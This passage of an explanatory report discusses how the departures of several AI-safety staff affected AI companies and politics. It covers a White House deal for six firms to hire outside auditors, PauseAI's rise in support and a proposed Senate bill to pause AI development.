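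On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). This goes some way towards the independent checks Benton wanted. How far it goes depends on what the auditors may see and publish, and on whether a company can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

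Coxon, Benton, Engels and Robinson were four people in an industry with thousands of researchers and engineers, so losing them as staff was not enough to slow the companies. The departures had their clearest effect on politics. Coxon's warning brought PauseAI its surge of support, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the fears of people building AI when he promised a bill to pause its development and ban superintelligence.

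It is harder to find a decision that a company made because somebody left, since the incidents, the coming elections and government pressure also gave the companies reasons to be more careful. Amodei still wants to control the pace of AI, but not to pause it.
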